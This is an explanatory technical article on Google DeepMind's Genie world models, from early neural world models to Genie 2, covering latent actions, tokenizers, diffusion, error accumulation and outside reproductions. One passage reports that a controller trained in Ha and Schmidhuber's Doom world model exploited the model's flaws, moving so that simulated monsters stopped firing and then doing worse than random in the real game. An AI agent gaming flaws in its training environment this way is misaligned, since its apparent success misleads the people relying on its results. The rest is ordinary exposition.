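# Google DeepMind's Genie World Models, from Genie 1 to Genie 4

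## What a playable world model is

Genie is a series of Google DeepMind AI models that generate worlds a person can move around in. Genie 1 (February 2024) made simple two-dimensional platform games, and Genie 4 (October 2026) makes photorealistic scenes with sound. In one Genie 2 scene, which starts from a still picture of a small robot in a wood, the user presses the W key and the robot steps forward. A neural network computes a plausible next image from the images so far and the key press. There is no game engine, so no program holds a list of the trees or a rule for walking. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues point out in *Genie 2* (2024) that the model even has to work out that the arrow keys should move the robot and not the trees or clouds.

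Researchers call this kind of network a world model, meaning a model that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. The term covers more than Genie. A world model for a factory robot might predict a few joint angles without producing any images. A playable world model produces images while a person or an agent (an AI system that chooses actions in an environment to pursue a goal) supplies the actions.

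### From pole balancing to Doom

Neural networks that predict the effects of actions go back to the 1980s. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990), Jürgen Schmidhuber connected a model network to a controller network that chose the actions. The model network received the last input from the environment and the latest action, and predicted the next input, including signals that Schmidhuber labelled pain and pleasure. Because the model network was a mathematical function with known slopes, the algorithm could work backwards through it to calculate how a different action would have changed the predicted pain, then adjust the controller to reduce that pain. The tasks were tiny, such as keeping a pole upright on a cart, and Schmidhuber warned that the model "may be wrong". In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, also from 1990, Thrun, Möller and Linden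 used a chain of learned world models to improve a plan before carrying it out.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, brought the scheme to video games, using a scenario from the shooter Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to take the current 64 numbers and the chosen action and predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable parameters, entirely on these predictions, without running the game. In the real game, the controller survived about 1,100 time steps on average, where 750 counted as solving the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this as the first work to make such training succeed at scale from raw images.

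The same experiments also revealed a problem that has persisted in the field. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. Ha and Schmidhuber could reduce or worsen this problem by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how random the predictions are. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller averaged 2,086 steps out of 2,100 in the simulation but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 for random movement. At 1.15, the simulated world was harsher and less predictable, and the controller averaged only 918 steps there but 1,092 in the real game.

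Training agents is also the reason Google DeepMind gives for building Genie. An agent that learns by trial and error needs somewhere to practise, and people have to build most such environments by hand. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Genie 1, names the lack of rich and diverse environments as one of the key limitations of this kind of training. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments and calls world models a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) contrasts this goal with the company's earlier agents for chess and Go, each of which worked in a single environment. Ha and Schmidhuber's model copied one room of one game, whereas Genie is supposed to generate any world that somebody can describe. Google DeepMind has begun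 to put its own agents into Genie worlds, but whether an agent would learn the world or its flaws is still an open question.

### Three ways to walk round a house

One test of a playable world model is to have a character walk around a house and return to the front door. Google DeepMind gave Genie 2 a version of this test by telling an agent to go behind a house.

In a conventional game, someone has to build a house before a player can explore it, specifying coordinates for its corners and images for its surfaces. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes the game's central loop as two steps: the program updates the state of the game according to the player's input, then renders that state as pixels. The back wall is in the computer's memory before the character reaches it, and the front door is in the same place when the character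 returns because nothing has moved it.

A video model can render a clip of the entire walk from a written description, without any geometry. The clip may be very convincing, but the viewer cannot stop halfway and turn left. *LIVE* (2026), a paper on long interactive video, notes that early video diffusion models produce clips of fixed length and offer no control over individual frames. Their advantage is that they process all the frames of a clip together, which lets them keep the last frame consistent with the first.

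A playable world model has neither the geometry nor the complete clip. It cannot plan the walk in advance, because the user has not yet chosen it. For each frame it draws a sample from a probability distribution of the form

P(frame *n* | frames 1 to *n* − 1, actions 1 to *n*),

that is, the next frame given the earlier frames and every action up to the latest. As the character turns the corner, the model invents a side wall that fits the front, and then a back wall that fits the side. By the time the character returns, the front door has been out of view for a while, and the only record of it lies in the earlier frames. If the model can still draw on those frames, it can paint the same door again. If it cannot, it will paint some door.

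NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, two techniques for turning images into navigable 3D scenes, recover the geometry by building an explicit representation of the space. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3 doesn't use one and that its consistency emerged from training. They argue that generating frame by frame makes its worlds more dynamic. But it also makes the door depend on what the model can recover from its own past output.

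### How a model draws the next frame

Even a small frame of 320 by 240 pixels contains 230,400 colour values, so world models compress images before predicting anything. Some compress them into *latents*, short lists of numbers that a network has learned to use in place of the picture. GameNGen, a Doom simulator by Valevski and colleagues, replaces each square of 8 by 8 pixels (192 colour values) with four numbers, and a decoder turns these back into pixels at the end. Other models use *tokens*, which are entries from a fixed list of codes. An image becomes a sequence of these entries, much as a sentence is a sequence of words from a dictionary. Genie 1 used tokens, and Genie 2 used latents.

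The *dynamics model* makes the prediction. In the first two Genies, it is a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer calculates how relevant each piece of its input is to every other piece. For video, a "causal mask" blocks connections to later frames, so each prediction uses only the past. In the standard design, doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons, so long histories take a lot of computation. According to Bruce and colleagues, a video can contain on the order of 10,000 tokens.

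*Autoregressive generation* means producing each frame from earlier frames and actions, so the model's output becomes part of its next input. *Diffusion* is a way of producing each frame. During training, engineers add random noise to real images and the network learns to remove it. To generate a frame, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the past frames and the action, until a picture is left. Parker-Holder and colleagues call Genie 2 an "autoregressive latent diffusion model", meaning that it makes frames in sequence, in compressed form, by removing noise.

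All of this has to happen within about 42 milliseconds per frame for a model to run at 24 frames per second (fps), the rate Google gives for Genie 3. On one of Google's TPU chips, GameNGen takes 10 milliseconds for each noise-removal step and another 10 for the decoder. It uses four steps, so each frame takes 50 milliseconds and the game runs at 20 fps. To reach 24 fps, the model would have to drop a step. Image generators ordinarily need dozens of steps, but Valevski and colleagues suspect that four are enough for Doom because its images are so alike and the previous frames determine most of the next one. They also made a *distilled version*, a faster model trained to imitate the slower one, which needs only one step and reaches 50 fps with some loss of quality.

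A world can respond more slowly than its frame rate suggests. The system in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) shows 20 frames per second but makes only ten predictions per second, so some frames appear without a new prediction.

### Why errors accumulate

Developers usually train a world model on recorded video. The model receives real past frames and predicts the next one, which is called teacher forcing. In use, only the first frame is real, so the model has to continue from frames it generated itself.

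Suppose the model places a window half a pixel too far to the left. The next prediction starts from the misplaced window and may shift it again. If every frame added the same error, the window would move 120 pixels in ten seconds at 24 fps, nearly a tenth of the width of a 720p screen. Real errors are less regular, but they compound rather than simply add up, because each flawed frame looks a little less like the training data and makes the predictions that follow less reliable. Researchers call this mismatch between the training data and the model's own output exposure bias. A game engine doesn't have this problem, because the pixels on the screen never go back into the state of the game.

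In GameNGen's first version, the picture deteriorated after only 20 to 30 frames, about a second of play, while the player stood still. Valevski and colleagues largely fixed this by adding noise to the past frames during training, which taught the network to correct faulty input. When human raters compared three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play with clips of the real game, they picked the real one only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The researchers, who knew where to look, could often tell the two apart within seconds.

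Staying in one scene may be harder for a world model than moving through changing ones. *StableWorld* (2026) reports that severe collapse was rare when the scene changed often but clear when the model stayed within one scene, where small shifts between frames built up. If the same is true of Genie, a flight down a canyon is an easier test than two minutes in one room, and demonstration videos, which tend to keep moving, mostly show the easier case.

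Newer methods train the model on its own output. *LIVE* reports that Self-Forcing, the best known of these methods, slows the decay, but that quality still falls once a session runs longer than those used in training. Users then see blurring detail, characters whose identity changes, slowing motion or a frozen picture, according to *ABot-World-0* (2026). Recall can also suffer. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) tested four models on redrawing rooms that an agent had visited earlier, and two of them lost almost all ability to retrieve the earlier views once their own predictions had entered the record. On its *Genie 4* page, Google DeepMind warns that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably as a simulation runs longer.

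### Memory, coherence time and session limit

Accounts of Genie refer to three different durations. *Memory* is how far back the model can use what it has already shown. *Coherence time* is how long a generated world stays visually and physically consistent. The *session limit* is how long a product lets a user stay in one world, regardless of how long the model could sustain it.

Suppose a model runs at 24 fps with a memory of 30 seconds (720 frames) and a coherence time of three minutes, in a product that limits sessions to 60 seconds. The user turns away from a red door, which leaves the screen at 0:10. If the user looks back at 0:35, the door is still red because it was last on screen 25 seconds earlier, within the model's memory. If the user instead looks back for the first time at 0:55, 45 seconds have passed, so the model generates a plausible door that is possibly blue, although the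 rest of the world still looks sound. The walls would begin to warp sometime after 3:00, but no user will see this because the session ends at 1:00.

| Duration | In the example | What the user notices when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 30 seconds | The red door comes back in another colour |
| Coherence time | 3 minutes | Walls and objects deform |
| Session limit | 60 seconds | The world closes |

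GameNGen shows that a model's coherence time can be much longer than its memory. The model has access to little more than three seconds of history, yet play stays stable for many minutes. Much of what matters in Doom is on the screen. The health and ammunition counters carry over from frame to frame, and the current view usually shows where the player is. The model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. If a player keeps shooting at nothing, an enemy may appear, because shooting and enemies went together in that data. Oasis, a Minecraft-like world model from Decart and Etched, had less information to work from. Willison (2024) reported that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to replace the surroundings with a new world.

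Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, the Genie 3 product page, lists a memory of up to a minute and consistency for several minutes. Project Genie, the web application through which subscribers used the model, ended each world after 60 seconds, but this limit was unrelated to the length of the model's memory.

Press accounts differ on how long Genie 2 could sustain a world. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reported a limit of 20 seconds. Google had claimed consistent worlds of up to a minute and said that most of its examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds, so the 20-second figure was the length of the demonstration clips. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* was more careful, giving 60 seconds as a theoretical limit and adding that the model often began to hallucinate much earlier.

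## Genie 1: learning controls from unlabelled game video

A world model needs training data that includes actions to learn how a world responds to them. Ha and Schmidhuber had such data because they ran Doom themselves and logged every move. Internet video is far more varied, but it has no record of the actions. When a character in a recorded platform game leaves the ground, a viewer has to guess whether the player pressed jump or an enemy knocked the character upwards.

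One solution is to label the video with the player's actions. Bruce and colleagues cite VPT, a 2022 project that trained a network on human play with recorded actions, then used it to guess the actions in a much larger stock of internet video. They object that such labels are costly to collect and may not carry over to other games. Genie 1 learned from hundreds of platform games, which share no single controller layout.

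Genie 1 therefore uses no labels. It infers a control, called a *latent action*, from what changed between each pair of neighbouring frames. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), whose first author Ashley Edwards later helped lead the Genie project, had already inferred latent actions from recordings of CoinRun, a simple platform game built for testing AI agents. The method worked best with five latent actions, although the game has seven real ones, probably because the recorded player rarely used some of them, such as moving left. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) traces the present form of the technique to Genie and to LAPO, a method for training agents from video. Genie's contribution was to apply the technique to tens of thousands of hours of internet video with an 11-billion-parameter model.

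### Cutting the video into tokens

Genie 1 has three parts: a video tokenizer with 200 million parameters, a latent action model with 300 million and a dynamics model with 10.1 billion. Google DeepMind trained the tokenizer first.

The tokenizer divides each frame into squares of 4 by 4 pixels. For each square, an encoder computes a list of 32 numbers and replaces it with the nearest list in a codebook of 1,024. The chosen list's position in the codebook is the square's token. A decoder rebuilds the frame from the chosen lists, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt frame and the original. This design is a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE).

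The training videos measure 160 by 90 pixels. That gives 40 squares across and 22.5 down, so the bottom row needs padding and the grid has 23 rows. The amount of training data follows from this:

- 40 × 23 = 920 tokens per frame
- 920 × 16 frames = 14,720 tokens per training sequence
- 14,720 × 512 sequences per batch × 125,000 training steps ≈ 942 billion tokens

The result matches the 942 billion tokens that Bruce and colleagues report. Using 22.5 rows would have given about 922 billion. By the same arithmetic, the filtered dataset contains roughly a trillion tokens, so training was slightly less than one pass through it.

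Genie 1 uses a spatiotemporal transformer in all three of its parts. One layer compares the 920 tokens within each frame with one another, and the next compares each position in the frame with the same position in earlier frames. For a sequence of 14,720 tokens, the two layers together make about 14 million comparisons, including those that the causal mask removes. A standard transformer would compare every token with all the others, which takes about 217 million comparisons per layer. Nearly all of Genie 1's comparisons are within frames, so doubling the length of the video roughly doubles the computation instead of quadrupling it.

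### Eight buttons without labels

The latent action model also has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder, but its codebook has only eight entries, each a list of 32 numbers. During training, the encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame. It condenses the change between them into 32 numbers and replaces these with the nearest codebook entry. The decoder must then reconstruct the next frame using only the earlier frames and that entry.

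A choice among eight options carries at most 3 bits per transition, while a frame of 920 tokens, each with 1,024 possible values, can take up to 9,200 bits. The decoder therefore has to predict almost everything about the next frame from the earlier ones, using the 3 bits only for what those frames don't determine.

Suppose a character stands on a ledge next to a flickering torch. Without an action code, the decoder would minimise its average error by blending the possible futures, drawing the character partly to the left and partly to the right. A code that separates left from right removes most of that error, especially if the camera follows the character and the whole background shifts too, while a code for the flame's brightness would correct only a few dozen pixels. With only eight codes, training favours large, frequent changes that the decoder can't predict from earlier frames. A falling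 character needs no code for the fall, because the decoder can continue the movement from those frames.

A very large codebook would remove this pressure, because the encoder could give each possible next frame its own code and the decoder could produce the frame from that code without learning what any action does. Bruce and colleagues found that adding codes helped, but it also made the worlds harder for people and AI agents to play, so the team settled on eight codes.

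The method has no built-in representation of buttons or players, so it relies on the player causing most of the large, unpredictable changes on the screen. This assumption is reasonable for platform games but less reasonable for a street full of traffic.

During play, there is no next frame to inspect, so Genie 1 runs without the latent action model's encoder and decoder. Of that model's 300 million parameters, it keeps only the codebook, which is eight lists of 32 numbers. The user picks a whole number from 0 to 7, and the program looks up the corresponding list. Nobody knows in advance what each number does, so the user has to learn. Bruce and colleagues compare this to "learning the buttons on a new controller" and report that each number had the same effect from one starting image to another. In their examples, the numbers correspond to moving left, moving right, jumping and doing nothing.

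### Filling in the next frame

The decoder in the latent action model exists only to train the codebook. The pictures a user sees come from the much larger dynamics model, which works with the tokenizer's tokens. Google DeepMind trained the dynamics model alongside the latent action model, but blocked the dynamics model's errors from altering the latent actions.

The dynamics model uses MaskGIT, a technique from image generation. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens, from half to all, and the model estimates the probability of each of the 1,024 codes at every hidden position. The penalty is the cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct token.

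In use, the system produces a frame as follows:

1. The tokenizer converts the starting picture into 920 tokens.
2. The user chooses an action, and the program adds its list of numbers, suitably transformed, to the internal representation of the frame.
3. The dynamics model starts with all 920 tokens of the next frame hidden. It predicts them, keeps some of its predictions, and predicts the rest again with the kept ones as context. It repeats this for 25 rounds.
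4. The tokenizer's decoder turns the finished tokens into pixels, and the tokens become part of the history for the next frame.

Choosing all 920 tokens at once could produce a character whose legs are jumping while the head stands still, because each token would be chosen without regard to the others. Choosing them one at a time would avoid this but require 920 runs of a 10-billion-parameter network. The model instead uses 25 rounds, choosing an average of about 37 tokens in each.

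Developers of world models commonly attach the action to the frame as a separate input. In step 2, Bruce and colleagues instead added it to the numbers that represent the frame because they found that this improved control, but the decision later caused trouble.

### Less video, but better

The training data came from publicly available videos whose titles contained keywords for 2D platform games. The title or description also had to include a word such as "speedrun" or "playthrough", and words such as "movie" or "unboxing" in the title ruled a video out. This produced 55 million 16-second clips at 10 frames per second, about 244,000 hours in total.

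Many clips showed menus or the faces of streamers. The team spent roughly ten hours rating 10,000 videos on a scale of 1 to 5. Using only the videos rated 1 or 5, they trained a small image classifier to tell the best from the worst. Filtering with the classifier cut the collection to 6.8 million clips, about 30,000 hours.

To judge the effect, they used the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A network trained to recognise what happens in videos converts every clip into a list of numbers describing its content and movement. The measure then treats each set as a bell-shaped cloud of points and calculates the distance between the clouds:

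FVD = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Here μ is the centre of a cloud, Σ describes its spread, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score is better, and zero means the two clouds have the same centre and spread. Filtering the training data improved the score of a model with 580 million parameters from 61.4, when trained on all 55 million clips, to 54.8, when trained on the 6.8 million clips that were kept.

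Bruce and colleagues then tested whether larger models would do better. They trained seven dynamics models with between 41 million and 2.7 billion parameters, each on about 750 billion tokens, and the final training loss fell with every increase in size. Raising the batch size from 128 to 448 sequences also lowered the loss of a 2.3-billion-parameter model. Based on these results, they built the final dynamics model. Training it took about 6.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, nearly ten times as many as the largest of the seven, and ran on 256 of Google's TPUv5p chips. The loss measures how well a model predicts hidden tokens in recorded video, which is related to how well its worlds play. However, outside researchers later found two versions of the system that had almost the same loss but produced very different worlds.

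### Measuring control

FVD cannot show whether a world obeys its user, because a model could produce beautiful footage and ignore every button. Bruce and colleagues therefore devised a second measure based on the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard score for the similarity of two images. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is 10 × log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels. The controllability measure is

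Δ_t PSNR = PSNR(x_t, x̂_t) − PSNR(x_t, x̂′_t).

In this formula, x_t is the real frame at time *t*. The model generates x̂_t with the latent actions inferred from the real video, and x̂′_t with random latent actions. If the actions made no difference, the two generated frames would be equally close to the real frame and the score would be around zero. The paper always uses *t* = 4, or 0.4 seconds of footage.

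The team used both measures to choose the latent action model's input. Using the tokenizer's tokens would have been simpler than going back to the raw pixels, since the tokenizer had already compressed the video.

| Training video | Input to the latent action model | FVD (lower is better) | Δ₄PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform games | Tokens | 38.8 | 1.33 |
| Platform games | Pixels | 40.1 | 1.91 |
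| Robots | Tokens | 257.8 | 1.65 |
| Robots | Pixels | 136.4 | 2.07 |

On platform games, using pixels instead of tokens made the picture slightly worse but the control clearly better. The control score rose from 1.33 to 1.91, which means that random actions produced about 1.55 times the squared error of the inferred ones, up from about 1.36 times. Bruce and colleagues chose pixels, and they suspect that the tokenizer discards some information about movement.

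The researchers also compared three tokenizers. One that processed each frame separately had an FVD of 114.5 and a controllability score of 1.39. Genie's tokenizer, in which each token also reflects earlier frames, scored 81.4 and 1.66. The third compared all tokens across space and time and used nearly twice as much memory as Genie's. It did worst on both measures, at 272.7 and 1.37, apparently because it overfitted its training data.

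The controllability score shows that the codes affect the picture, but a code with a strong effect could still mean "left" in one game and "jump" in another. The paper's evidence for consistency is mainly pictures, in which the same code, applied five times to several starting frames from the platform-game dataset, moves the characters in the same way. Other examples start from images unlike the training videos, such as sketches, photographs and generated images. In one generated landscape, the foreground moved faster than the distant background, an effect called parallax that is common in platform games. These examples show what the model can do, but not how often it fails.

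### Copying an expert in CoinRun

An experiment with CoinRun was a stricter test of whether the codes were consistent. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which the character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates every level from a number, so researchers can produce as many new levels as they need.

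Bruce and colleagues took recordings of an expert AI agent playing CoinRun and hid its button presses. The latent action model, trained on internet videos that almost certainly did not include CoinRun, labelled each transition between frames with one of its eight codes. A second network then learned to predict the code for the expert's next move from the recent frames. To play the game, the network's codes had to be translated into buttons. The researchers took a small number of expert moves with known buttons, used the latent action model to assign each a code, and listed the buttons that occurred with each code.

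With 200 labelled moves in the dictionary, the imitator solved as many levels as an "oracle" that had learned from the expert's real button presses throughout. This held for both easy and hard levels, with scores averaged over five training runs. The dictionary translates each code the same way whatever is on screen, so if code 3 had meant "jump" in a cave and "left" in a forest, the translation would have failed in one of them. The result is therefore good evidence that the codes have stable meanings.

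But the imitator learned from recordings of the real CoinRun and then played the real game. It never trained inside a world that Genie generated, though Google DeepMind had said it was building world models to train agents in them. Bruce and colleagues showed that Genie could continue pictures from games of this kind, and left training agents in its worlds to future work.

The researchers also trained a separate model with 2.5 billion parameters on videos of robot arms from about 130,000 demonstrations, 209,000 episodes from an earlier robot project and some simulations. The arms' real commands had been recorded, but the researchers left them out. The model reached an FVD of 82.7 on held-out video and learned codes that moved the arm down, up or left from different starting pictures. It also reproduced the way a bag of crisps deforms when a gripper pushes it. This suggests that the method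 does not depend on the conventions of platform games, although a robot arm filmed by a fixed camera, like a character in a platform game, causes most of the change in the video.

### Slow, forgetful and closed

Genie 1 has a memory of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of footage. Bruce and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to keep a world consistent for long. They also warn that the model can produce unrealistic futures.

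Genie 1 ran at about one frame per second. Its training footage had ten frames per second, so a one-second jump took about ten seconds to play, and the user had to supply an action for each frame. The base resolution was 160 by 90 pixels, and the team trained a larger decoder to produce the 360p videos on the project's website.

Google DeepMind did not release a playable demo, the model weights, the training videos or examples from those videos. Bruce and colleagues wrote that they first wanted to consult researchers and the game community, so that any later release would be "respectful, safe and responsible". They published the paper and presented it at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper's appendix describes a small version of the model that others could build.

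The appendix describes how to collect 10 million transitions of CoinRun by pressing random buttons and train a small tokenizer on them for three days on a single chip. A small dynamics model and a latent action model with six codes are then trained together, and the whole process takes less than a week. Bruce and colleagues report that the resulting actions are consistent and resemble those of the original game, but they give no scores for this version.

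### What outsiders could reproduce

Three groups rebuilt Genie 1 from the paper. Their results confirm that the basic method works on CoinRun, but the groups disagree about whether the published recipe is enough. None of them repeated the 11-billion-parameter model's training on internet video.

Willi, Jackson and Foerster were first, with *Jafar*, an open version of Genie presented at a workshop in 2024. They reported "visually consistent" video from a model that trains on a single graphics chip. Kazemi, Savov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration*, trained Jafar themselves and found that it produced many visual artefacts when given one frame and a series of actions. Most of these vanished when they also supplied the real later frames, which suggested to them that Jafar was relying on information from those frames that a player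 could never provide.

In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) report that their own version of Genie, GenieRedux, scored 17.91 on PSNR with Jafar's settings, against Jafar's 12.66. With their preferred settings and seven latent actions, they report that GenieRedux learned to reproduce all seven actions of the game CoinRun.

Kazemi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy was lost without labels by training a second version that received the true button presses. When predicting ten frames from one, the version with latent actions scored 25.51 on PSNR and the version with true actions scored 33.41, which means the latent version's squared error was about six times as large. After both had trained on the play of a more skilful agent, which reached later parts of the levels, they scored 31.97 and 34.44 respectively on a more varied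 test. When Savov and colleagues extended the work to 200 retro games, they replaced latent actions with the real ones, which were already available from their automated players. Their success with many games therefore provides little evidence about Genie's central claim.

In *Jasmine*, Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) strictly followed the architecture and settings in Genie's appendix, but the generated video deteriorated, both in their own code and in Jafar. They fixed this by giving the dynamics model the action as an extra token in front of the frame, instead of adding it to the numbers that represent the frame, as Genie does. With that change, the model simulated CoinRun faithfully. The two variants had nearly the same training and validation loss, so the fault only became visible when the models generated frames.

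This is the opposite of what Bruce and colleagues had found about adding actions. It is also hard to reconcile with GenieRedux, which adds them as Genie does and still learned usable controls. Mahajan and colleagues suspect the discrepancy comes from an ambiguity in the Genie paper, which can be read as extending MaskGIT, a technique for single images, to video in more than one way. A developer might hide the same share of tokens throughout a sequence, choose a different share for each frame, or leave some frames entirely visible, as they would be during play. The groups also used different amounts of data and other settings, so the cause is uncertain.

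Jasmine's results on the value of labels are more favourable to Genie, because versions with true actions and latent actions performed about equally well. Mahajan and colleagues also replaced MaskGIT with a form of diffusion, using the same number of steps per frame, and got better results without tuning the settings. Their code completed the CoinRun exercise in under nine hours on one graphics chip, while Jafar had needed more than 100, so the small recipe can now be checked quickly. Checking the large model would still require a filtered collection of internet video and far more computing power.

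### When the biggest change is not the player's

Platform games suit latent actions because the player's character and the camera cause most of the movement. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out mathematically what happens elsewhere. They simplified the networks to linear functions and wrote the next observation as

o′ = o + q + ε,

where *o* is the current observation, *q* the change that the action causes and *ε* every other change. If neither kind of change is correlated with the current observation, they proved, training such a model is equivalent to principal component analysis of *q* + *ε*. This is a statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The model keeps as many of these directions as its bottleneck allows, and nothing in the procedure separates *q* from *ε*. If the action causes every change,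 the model can recover the actions completely. If passing cars change the picture more than the player does, it encodes cars.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more random behaviour makes better training data. If every player jumps at the edge of a pit, the image of the pit already predicts the jump, so the latent action adds less information. This creates a trade-off for Genie, because random play in CoinRun rarely gets past the start of a level, while skilled players on the internet get much further but behave more predictably. The proof covers continuous latent actions, and Zhang and colleagues left discrete codes like Genie's to later work.

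Experiments support the concern about background movement. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) tested LAPO on simulated control tasks with distracting changes in the scene and found that it was poor at learning useful actions. Providing the true actions for only 2.5 per cent of the data while latent actions were being learned improved the resulting agents' performance by a factor of 4.3 on average.

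Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, found that latent actions can encode parts of the next picture as well as the movement. They used LAPA, a method that learns discrete latent actions from robot videos, with pairs of videos in which two different robots perform the same motion. The encoder received the current frame of one robot and the next frame of the other. If the latent action had contained only the movement, the decoder would have drawn the first robot in its new position, but it drew something closer to the second robot. Genie's codebook limits such leakage to 3 bits per frame. Genie's controllability score could not detect the leakage, because codes inferred from the real next frame would raise the score even if they partly encoded scenery.

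Three bits are also too few for ordinary video. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models at Meta on a large collection of online videos that were not limited to games or robots. Models with discrete codes predicted the future little better than a model without actions. Continuous latent actions, with limits on how much information they could hold, captured events such as a person walking into the room, which the researchers could transfer from one video to another. The videos had no body or character in common, so the latent actions described changes at particular places in the camera's view.

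A latent action may also not keep its meaning in a different kind of world. *Olaf-World* (2026) points out that the usual training method uses isolated clips and does nothing to make a latent action mean the same thing in different environments. Genie's latent actions were consistent anyway, perhaps because platform games have so much in common, including the side view and the direction of gravity.

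Research since Genie has mostly continued to infer actions from video but no longer limits them to eight options. *OneLA* (2026), from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, learns a latent action made up of 32 continuous numbers from 1.79 million clips of games, navigation, driving and robots. A person could not control 32 numbers directly, so small additional networks, trained on labelled examples, translate keyboard keys or driving commands into latent actions. Garrido and colleagues used a similar translator with a model trained only on natural videos, and it planned robot movements almost as well as models trained on labelled robot data. Both systems still need some recorded actions, as Genie 1 did when it used 200 recorded moves to match its latent actions to the controls of CoinRun.

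## Genie 2: three-dimensional worlds from one image

Google DeepMind announced Genie 2 on 4 December 2024, ten months after Genie 1. A user supplies one picture and then moves through the scene with a keyboard and mouse. W, A, S and D move the character and the space bar makes it jump, as in other games. Genie 1's users had to discover what each of eight numbered codes did. Genie 2's worlds also have depth, so a character can walk behind a house as well as past it.

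Most of the starting pictures came from Imagen 3, Google's text-to-image model at the time. A person describes a world, Imagen 3 draws it, and Genie 2 continues from the picture. The team also started worlds from photographs and an artist's concept drawings, one of which shows a savanna with floating, jelly-like robots.

### From tokens to latents

Parker-Holder and colleagues explain the architecture in a few sentences and a diagram. To begin, an encoder compresses the starting picture into a grid of latents. Each new frame then takes three steps:

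1. The user presses a key or moves the mouse.
2. A large transformer receives the latents of the past frames and the user's actions. It starts from random noise and removes the noise until it has the latents of the next frame.
3. A decoder turns these latents into pixels, and the latents join the history for the following frame.

The encoder and decoder are the two halves of an autoencoder. Sander Dieleman, who advised the Genie 2 team, describes the usual training procedure in *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025). Engineers first train the autoencoder by itself to compress a signal and restore it, then train a generative model on the compressed version. Google DeepMind trained Genie 1 in the same order, but its compressed frames consisted of codes from a list of 1,024, whereas a latent can take any value in a continuous range.

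Genie 2 uses diffusion to predict frames because its latents have continuous values. Genie 1's dynamics model could assign a probability to each of the 1,024 codes, but no model can list every possible value of a continuous latent. In training, the program adds noise ε to a real frame's latents, and the network produces an estimate ε_θ of that noise. The standard training objective is to minimise the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ‖². In use, different starting noise leads to different finished frames, so the model can generate one possible future instead of a blend of several.

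The transformer uses a causal mask, as large language models do. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Parker-Holder calls Genie "more of a language model than a classic video model".

### Making a key press count

Past frames largely determine the next one. If a character has been walking straight ahead for two seconds, a model that ignored the keyboard would still get nearly every pixel right. Its training error would be only slightly higher, but a player would notice the fault immediately. Parker-Holder and colleagues write that they use *classifier-free guidance* to make Genie 2 easier to control.

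Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed the technique for generating images from a label, such as a breed of dog. At each noise-removal step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the label and once without it. With a key press *a* in place of the label, the formula is

ε̂ = ε(a) + w × [ε(a) − ε(∅)],

where ε(a) is the estimate that takes the key press into account, ε(∅) is the estimate with the key press blanked out, and *w* is the strength of the guidance. Whatever the past frames would have predicted anyway appears in both estimates and cancels out in the brackets, leaving only the difference that the key makes. A strength of 0 gives the key its ordinary effect, and a strength of 1 doubles it. One network can make both estimates because the program blanks out the label in a random share of the training examples. Ho and Salimans found that a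 share of 10 or 20 per cent worked better than 50.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Vid2World*, applied the same formula to a user's latest action when they converted an ordinary video model into a playable one. For an ideal network, they show, guidance amounts to drawing the next frame from the distribution

P̃(frame | action, history) ∝ P(frame | history) × [P(frame | action, history) / P(frame | history)]^(1 + w).

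The ratio in the brackets is greater than 1 for any frame that the key press makes more likely, and the exponent exaggerates it. Suppose the past frames alone give a 10 per cent chance that the character turns left, and pressing the left key raises this to only 60 per cent. With *w* = 1, the chance becomes 95 per cent. Real networks match this calculation only roughly because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference between two learned estimates need not correspond to any consistent set of probabilities.

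Huang and colleagues measured the benefit on videos of a robot arm. Guidance, together with the training it requires, improved the FVD from 28.6 to 22.4. It also raised the PSNR from 23.4 to 23.9, which is about 11 per cent less squared error. The PSNR gain is more relevant to control, because PSNR compares each generated frame with the real frame that followed the recorded command.

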